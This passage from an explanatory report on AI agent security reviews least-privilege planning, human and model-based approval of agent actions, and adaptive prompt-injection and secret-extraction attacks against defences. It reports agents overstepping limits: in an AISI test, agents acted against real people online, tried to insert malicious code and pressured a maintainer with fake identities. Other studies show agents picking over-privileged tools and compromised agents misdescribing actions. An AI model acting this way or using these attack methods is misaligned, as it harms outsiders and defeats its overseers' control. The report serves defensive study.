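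Scores recover slowly. The sample bank policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so after one refusal an agent would need 79 normal actions to regain that permission. An attacker could also use this to shut the agent down by planting an instruction that provokes three refusals, even though each refusal worked correctly.

### Least privilege depends on the plan

The controls described so far take the agent's plan as given and limit the permissions for carrying it out. In Zhou and Zhang's report-writing example, the agent can process the approved records locally or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both plans would produce a good enough report. If the system checks only the hosted plan, it may correctly classify every permission as necessary for that plan, even though the task requires far less access.

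They therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan:

choose π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

*Π_q(g)* is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*. *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set the agent already has. If the agent may read the approved records and deliver the report but may not share data with the hosted service, it can use only the local plan. If *G* doesn't cover any plan in *Π_q(g)*, the agent can request a specific extra permission, offer a more modest result, or ask the user to clarify the task.

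Two plans are sometimes hard to rank. One might need sensitive files on the user's computer, while the other sends less sensitive data to an outside company. In such cases, Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the trade-off instead of a single answer.

Models do not reliably choose the less privileged option on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) call a choice over-privileged if the agent picks a more powerful tool before ruling out a less powerful one that could do the job. Their benchmark offers ordinary and high-privilege tools, any of which can do the task, and makes the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error. Over-privileged choices were common across eleven models and became more common after these failures. Telling the agent to follow least privilege helped only slightly once failures had accumulated.

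A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labelled each tool with its privilege level. Over-privileged choices fell in every model that had made them at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. Labels are easy to add, but the agent can still ignore them.

### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

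In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

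AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The same access let them contact strangers without breaking out of their test environment. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the implementation allowed far more effects than AISI had meant to authorise. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

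The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. However, some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but what the agents had left online remained. One agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Nobody had granted those agents access, so a chain of delegation tokens would not have recorded it. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the remaining material. It is now building finer network controls into these tests, and its staff must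 justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

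## When should a person approve an action?

Many of the controls described so far leave the hardest decisions to a person. For example, Progent requires a person's approval before it expands a policy, and SUDP requires approval before each use of a credential. These approvals improve security only if people read the requests and can tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

### Allow, ask or deny

Agent products commonly offer three settings for each tool: run it without asking, ask the user first, or block it. GitLab sets these defaults, which administrators can change:

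| Type of tool | Default | Risk this accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Always Allow | The agent may take in planted instructions or confidential data without anybody noticing |
| Write | Always Ask | Frequent requests may train users to approve without reading |
| Delete | Always Ask | One careless approval may destroy something permanently |

GitLab also says that a tool with no configured rule defaults to "Always Allow", which contradicts the defaults for writing and deleting. An administrator should therefore set explicit rules for tools that write or delete.

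When GitLab's agent needs approval, the user sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. But the description can be incomplete or wrong, in which case the user approves something different from what runs.

### Approving a description or an operation

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, borrow a rule from online payments. European regulations tie the code that approves a payment to the amount and the payee, so changing either one cancels the approval. For agents, the paper argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

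Their reference design has the user sign one exact operation, as SUDP does, and also controls what the user sees:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on another machine. The gateway turns the call into a fixed record of the tool, every argument, every recipient and an expiry time.
2. The gateway builds an approval card from this record and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
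3. The user approves with a passkey, and the gateway runs the stored record once. If the agent has changed the arguments in the meantime, nothing runs.

In the main example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, which has been compromised, adds a blind copy to an outsider and leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email. The description therefore matches the user's request, while the card built from the call lists both recipients. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the email when given the description and refused it when given the card. The researchers did not test people, so the result does not show how many users would notice the second address.

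Common developer tools often fall short of this standard. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and were able to test eight for whether an action could change between approval and execution. Four of the eight allowed such changes.

An approval can also go out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes approvals that can be used only once and that lapse if the target, the value or the surrounding conditions change. If a manager approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer allows the payment.

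### When the exact operation is still not enough

For some operations, an approval prompt can show every argument and still reveal little about what the operation will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for rebuilding a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" does, so a person could see the same prompt whether the command deletes old build files or the source code and its history.

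The person approving an action may also lack information about the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds `report.csv` from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but they don't show where the file's contents came from.

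Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
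| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising that information, the final step, may have had no effect, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took about twice as long as with a short description. Few people will spend half a minute on each prompt when an agent produces dozens in a session.

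### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

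Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Repetition clearly made testers worse at catching the dangerous command, but most missed it even when they had seen few prompts. They were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, and they refused 45% of the unsafe ones based on just a short description. The two studies used different requests, but it seems likely that people are much less likely to catch an unsafe request in the middle of other work than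 when reviewing is their only task.

Many users eventually turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of 290 incident reports, and uninformative prompts were a factor in 31.

A compromised agent could keep sending approval requests until the user gets tired and gives in. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven developer tools for a limit on the number of requests, and none had one. Their own design does, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

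### Does asking less often make people more careful?

One remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals, in the hope that they read the requests that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

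One group of users decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overstepped. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Overstepping actions approved when the user was asked |
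|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. In the second group, the model referred every overstepping action to the user, and users still approved almost half of them. In the third group, people put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 81% of their rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, though Yan's data cannot confirm this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

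Fewer prompts are still a good idea, because people will switch off a system that interrupts them constantly. But these results mean that the system has to make good decisions without the user, or ask the user better questions.

### Limits, groups and sandboxes

A reusable approval can reduce how often a user is asked, but "always allow this tool" permits too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which offers narrower choices. A user who approves an email with an attachment can also allow later emails to the same recipient with files from the same folder. ConLeash asks again only when a call goes beyond these limits, much as Progent asks only about changes that expand an agent's permissions.

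In a study with 16 users, ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls based on earlier approvals. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions, in which 291 of 1,435 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, and an ordinary "Always Allow" caught none. However, Li and colleagues labeled the calls using their own definition of a limit, and going beyond a limit is not always harmful. ConLeash relies on a language model to classify each call, so it can miss a call that exceeds a limit or ask for approval unnecessarily.

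Users who write their own reusable rules often make them too broad. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had allowed any command that starts with `python`, which in practice permits almost anything. OpenAI recommends rules for specific commands instead, such as the command that runs a project's tests.

Another remedy is to group related calls into one decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products with approval prompts still ask about single commands or calls, while a research system called IsolateGPT bundles related actions. There is little evidence that grouping improves security. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, but users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger. Approval of a group also needs to specify the exact arguments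 of each call, or permission to "update the team" could cover any message to anyone.

Sandboxes remove the need for many approval requests because a command that can't reach anything important can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This is the largest reduction among these three remedies, and it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. But sandboxing doesn't help with actions that are meant to affect the outside world, such as sending an email or paying a bill.

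### Letting a second model decide

Claude Code's "auto mode" gives most of the remaining decisions to a second model. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it is the built-in default on every plan in later versions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that allow file reading and edits inside the project, and a two-stage classifier that checks riskier actions, such as shell commands. The classifier is similar to the cascade that Anthropic uses on prompts and replies. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

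The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. However, the classifier may lack the information needed to tell whether a job the agent is trying to cancel belongs to the user.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

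OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with this feature, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. That rate is even higher than the one for human users of Claude Code, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careful or careless.

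### What misleads the second model

An automated approver can make mistakes even without an attacker. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on routine jobs such as deleting old files. Claude Code's approver allowed 54% of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope, Codex's allowed 93% and Qwen Code's allowed 80%. The approvers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions.

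In a typical case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the approver allowed it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

These miss rates don't contradict the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because that experiment used commands that looked dangerous. But deleting a colleague's old files looks exactly like deleting one's own. A stronger model might not help, since it can't apply a rule nobody has given it.

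An approver that reads only text can also miss what a program will do. Wu and colleagues hid harmful behaviour inside tools that users had asked an agent to run. Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, CAPER, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the effects to an approver model. If the model rejects the effects, CAPER undoes the changes. The share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%, and CAPER blocked only 2% of matching tasks with harmless tools. Wu and colleagues did not test programs that detect the trial run and delay their harmful actions until it ends.

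Deliberate attacks are a further risk. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, which lowered the miss rate to 7%. OpenAI warns that its own reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

### Which decisions to leave to the user

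In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding one sentence to the request helped more than using a stronger model. The sentence stated whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system. Without it, approvers missed 67–92% of the 132 actions that had broken an unstated rule. With it, they missed 8–26% and also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the wording from the benchmark's answers, so ordinary users would probably leave something out.

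Users therefore seem to get more from setting limits at the start than from judging each command. For the mail assistant, the employee could name Priya as the only recipient and the budget as the only source. The assistant would then need to ask only before going beyond those limits, for example by writing to somebody outside the firm. The card should list every recipient and the source of every attachment.

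Asking a person to approve an action is still justified when the action is both serious and hard to undo, even if a second model has approved it. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence on fatigue suggests setting aside time for these reviews, separate from routine prompts.

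## How well do these controls hold against inputs crafted to defeat them?

Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from tests that used fixed texts, written in advance. A real attacker can see what gets refused, change the text and try again. Adaptive attacks, developed this way against a particular defence, often beat defences that look strong against fixed texts.

### Three kinds of failure

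A public library might forbid its chat assistant to give away the ending of a mystery novel, reserve more than five books for one member, or lend reference books. Each rule can fail in a different way.

The rule about endings needs a classifier, a model that scores the content, because a reply can reveal a murderer in too many ways to list. A reader might fool the classifier by finding a question whose answer names the murderer but still scores as harmless.

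A program can enforce the limit of five books every time because it is an exact rule. But a publisher might hide an instruction on its web page that makes the assistant reserve five copies of the publisher's new novel for a member who wanted a travel guide. The program would allow this unwanted reservation because it is within the limit.

The ban on lending reference books works only if the catalogue is accurate. If a librarian has entered an atlas as an ordinary book, the assistant will lend it, even if the software applies the rule reliably. The policy itself can also be wrong, for instance if its author forgot about rare maps.

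These failures need different remedies. The library might retrain the classifier, let the assistant reserve only titles the member has named, or correct the catalogue. Earlier tests included similar cases, such as AgentDojo attacks that get the agent to book the wrong hotel with a tool it needs for the task. FORGE's guarantee also assumes that its record of events is accurate. An attack success rate rarely shows which of the three failures occurred. The adaptive tests below deal almost entirely with defences that depend on a model's judgement.

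### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes attacks on twelve existing defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

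They mainly used automated search, in which a program proposes an attack text, receives a score for how well the text worked, and revises it. For each defence, they picked the kind of search they thought most likely to succeed.

| How the defence works | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds wording to the model's prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
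| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

For comparison, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences tested there, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

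The new rates don't measure the chance that a single attempt works. In one version of the search, for example, each session included five tries at a test case, and only the best one counted. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then adjust their text. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. On a subset of the challenges, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. That comparison favors the participants, since only one of them had to succeed.

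Both kinds of attacker had help that a criminal might lack. The search program received the detectors' confidence scores, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing. They chose these conditions because security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and has ample resources. A company can slow the search by hiding its scores, but hiding the design may not be enough, since MELON failed in 76% of cases even though the search program was given no explicit information about it.

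None of the twelve defences was an exact rule on tool calls, though MELON comes closest. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. A program compares the calls, but the result depends on what the model does in each run, and nobody has specified which calls are allowed.

The study therefore doesn't test a rule such as "send mail only to Priya". No wording in an email can make a stranger's address match hers, so an adaptive attacker would have to find harm that the assistant can do while writing to Priya, or an error in the policy. Nasr and colleagues did not measure how often attackers succeed at either.

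### Why a fixed test flatters the defence

Developers often use known attacks to design a defence, then test it on attacks of the same kind. A high score may mean only that the defence recognises those attacks. In most uses of machine learning, such a score is still useful because many future cases will resemble the test cases, but an attacker can deliberately choose cases that don't. Nasr and colleagues warn that if the only evidence for a defence is that it stops nearly every attack in a public benchmark, it is often one of the easiest to beat.

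*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a small open-source project in which one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 after an attacker took its design into account. Another detector had a perfect score on artificial test data released with the project. In a set of 50 new business documents, it caught none of the 30 that contained planted instructions, although nobody had adapted them to evade it.

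The full set of detectors did better, catching all 20 texts that had been adapted to defeat one detector in the set. But those texts targeted only that detector, so this doesn't show how the full set would do against an attacker who targeted all of it. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working even against several detectors combined.

Figures from companies need the same care. For example, Anthropic reported a block rate of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier, but that figure covers only one known jailbreak technique. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block a new technique.

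Claims of a successful attack can also be wrong. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the case shows why testers should check where an answer came from and whether it is harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled.

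### An output filter that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) gave an attacker much more time. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into the instructions of a model that talked to users. A second model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and learning from the replies. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

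Each reply received a score from 0 to 1. Each secret in the reply added 0.3, while the assistant's name and long phrases from its instructions added smaller amounts. The table shows how many rounds each configuration lasted before a reply scored at least 0.9.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
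| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority for the developer's instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these defences together | Not reached in 500 |
| All of them except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the model's instructions. Only the two configurations that included it leaked nothing. The researchers repeated each test three times and still found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks for these repeats, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

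Without the filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks. No reply scored above 0.1, and a single secret would have added 0.3, so this configuration leaked fragments of its instructions but never a complete secret in its original form. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that layering limited the damage, but their main finding, that only output filtering held, makes the layered defence sound weaker than it was.

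The filter's perfect record is also partly due to the scoring. Both the filter and the scoring program looked for exact text, so a reply that conveyed a secret in an altered form would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The attacking model learned from the scores, so its training would not have rewarded it for altering secrets in this way. Deep and colleagues mention this weakness and suggest adding a second check that judges meaning, but that check would again rely on a model that could be fooled.

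An exact output filter therefore suits a short list of known values, such as access tokens, when the main risk is that the model will repeat one of them verbatim. It doesn't work for information with no fixed wording, such as the gist of a merger plan or instructions for making a weapon. Even for a token, keeping it out of the model's reach is safer than filtering, because the mail assistant cannot reveal a password that only the gateway holds. Deep and colleagues also recommend this approach.

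Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. The paper's results from longer tests are still useful. In the first 25 rounds, the defence with security rules at both ends leaked in 0.4% of attacks, and the worst reply scored 0.05. By round 277, the leak rate was 3.8% and the worst score was 0.95. Scores stayed near zero for a long time before the secrets suddenly came out, so a short test would have missed the danger.

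The researchers also tested three models with their normal safety settings but no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst score, when a reply revealed all three secrets. But each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude's better result could be partly due to weaker attacks.

### Pop-ups that catch web agents

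Agents that operate websites have to interpret what they see on a page, including advertisements and pop-ups. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for such agents in November 2026. The test pop-ups looked like ordinary website notices, but their button led somewhere harmful, which a screenshot could not show. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

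The tests used two agents built on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. For each page and defence, an automated attacker had up to ten rounds to improve the pop-up. Its attacks then succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both agents.

That average is weaker evidence about adaptive attacks than it seems. With no defence, the original pop-ups worked on 92.0% of runs with the screenshot agent and 89.3% with the other. Most of the defences made almost no difference to these fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker had little left to gain. The table shows the three defences that made fixed attacks less successful on at least one agent.

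| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed → adaptive attack | Agent with page elements, fixed → adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which looks for signs of an attack in the screenshot | 24.3% → 78.3% | 15.9% → 80.6% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 60.9% → 88.3% | 70.4% → 74.1% |
| ICD, which gives the agent examples of careful behaviour | 36.9% → 69.8% | 90.9% → 95.2% |

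SnapGuard's early success was partly luck, because nearly all of its alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity and the test pages happened to look plain. DeAction provided protection, but it also raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the agent that received page elements.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages, and the attack's success rate fell from around 90% to zero. That result is weak evidence of how WARD would handle a new attack, because the test used fixed pages of the kind it had been trained on. The retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot agent and 77% with the other agent, compared with about 1% before retraining. Few people would keep using an agent that stopped at most cookie notices and sale announcements.

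Pages that had worked on the original agents also worked, unchanged, on agents built on two other models 84% to 95% of the time. Those agents may have been easy targets anyway, but the result suggests that an attacker can prepare an attack on a model they run themselves and use it on an agent they have never contacted.

These defences, like the twelve from 2025, all rely on judging appearances or intentions. Zhang and colleagues did not test an exact rule on web traffic, such as one that lets the browser send data only to sites the user has named. Such a rule would not depend on the wording of a pop-up, but it would also block some legitimate sign-in pages run by other companies.

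### What developers report about their own models

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's pre-release tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that no attack worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

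Later models appear to do better, but the tests behind the figures change between system cards. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The attack success rate on coding was 0% for the older Opus 4.6, so the attacks or tasks had probably become harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

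TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when an attack arrived directly in the chat, and higher ones when it arrived through tools and outside content. An outsider attacking the mail assistant would use the second route.

A buyer comparing these figures needs to know whether each rate covers a single attempt or many attempts on the same target, because the two rates can differ greatly.

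### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
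|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a control makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which a program can often make in an afternoon.

Real attempts are seldom independent. In more than a fifth of cases, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed. If attempts had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have taken the cumulative rate past 78.6% by the eighth try, and by the 200th they would almost certainly have succeeded. Some cases were probably easy to attack and others very hard. If attempts succeed 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half, the average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a random target succeeds is only 43%.

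Learning makes later attacks more likely to succeed, because the attacker can use each failure to work out what to change. In Deep and colleagues' tests, the later attacks were much more successful than the early ones. Extrapolating from the failure rate in the first 25 rounds would not have predicted the sudden leak of every secret.

Defenders can also learn from repeated attempts. One of Munirathinam's tools keeps a running record of suspicious input from each source. After ten texts that each scored slightly too low to block, it blocked a later text that it would normally have let through. This works only if the tool can link the texts to the same source.

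A rate limit changes how long an attack takes. If an account may make only ten attempts a day, 100 attempts take ten days, and the 63% stays the same unless somebody notices in the meantime. A ban can end the attack. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure leads to a ban 10% of the time. The chance of success before the ban is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 62%. The identity checks and hardware keys that providers require for sensitive access therefore also help against jailbreaks, because they make the tenth account much harder to get than the first.

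None of this works well against prompt injection, because the attacker is an outsider with no account to lose. The attacker can also send one email to each of 10,000 people at different firms instead of 100 emails to one person. If the attack works on 1% of their AI assistants, it will succeed about 100 times, and no firm will have seen more than one attempt. An attacker who has already practised on a similar agent may have a success rate far above 1%.

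### What theory says about filters

Better classifiers can lower the chance that any one attack succeeds, but some theoretical results suggest that no filter can bring it to zero for every possible request. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make three arguments in *LLM Censorship* about filters that judge the meaning of a model's text.

A model can write programs and follow them, so judging its reply may require working out what a program does. Rice's theorem shows that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour. The theorem applies to programs with unlimited time and memory, and to filters that must never be wrong. A filter can avoid the problem by refusing every program it can't analyse, but it will then refuse many harmless ones.

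They also argue that if the model and the attacker share a reversible code, a harmless-looking text can stand for a forbidden one, and a filter that doesn't know the code can't recover the meaning. This assumes that the model can use the code without losing its abilities. Anthropic's tests suggest that current models do lose some ability, since attacks that disguised or scattered the content lowered Claude Opus 4's score on science questions by a third or more.

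The argument with the most practical weight is that harmless requests can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose a firm's assistant may report salary totals but must never reveal one person's salary. A department of five, including Priya, earns £250,000 in total. The other four earn £196,000. Each total is an ordinary budget figure, but anyone who has both can subtract:

£250,000 − £196,000 = £54,000

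The two totals together reveal Priya's salary, although the assistant never stated it. A filter that checks one reply at a time would allow both. To prevent the disclosure, it would have to block totals that managers need for their work.

A filter that remembers earlier replies could notice that someone had asked for both totals. But two employees could each ask for one total and share the answers, or an attacker could spread the requests across several accounts, or across different companies' models so that no single provider sees all the pieces. This works only if the attacker knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Subtracting one total from another is easy, but assembling a weapon from separate chemistry answers may take much of the expertise the attacker hoped to get from the model.

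*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no filter with less computing power than the model can tell from harmless ones. In effect, the filter doesn't have enough time to work out what such a prompt means, though the model does. The proof relies on a standard kind of assumption in cryptography, that certain puzzles take a fixed amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

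The proof shows that this weakness can exist, but not that every commercial model has it or that attackers can use it today. It also concerns filters outside the model. It doesn't directly apply to a probe on the model's activations, like the one in Anthropic's current design, because such a probe can use the model's own processing of the prompt. The proof applies more naturally to the common setup where a small classifier screens prompts for a much larger model.

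An exact rule on a tool call avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't judge meaning. A program can always check whether a recipient is on a list, whatever the prompt contains and however much computing the model uses. But permitted actions, like permitted replies, can combine to cause harm, as when an agent reads customer records and then emails them to an outsider.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

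Defenders often reply that an imperfect control is good enough if beating it takes more effort or money than the attack is worth. Some of the evidence supports this. In Deep and colleagues' test, written priorities and repeated rules lasted five to six times as long as written security rules alone. Paid attackers also took longer to beat successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though a determined one can get past them.

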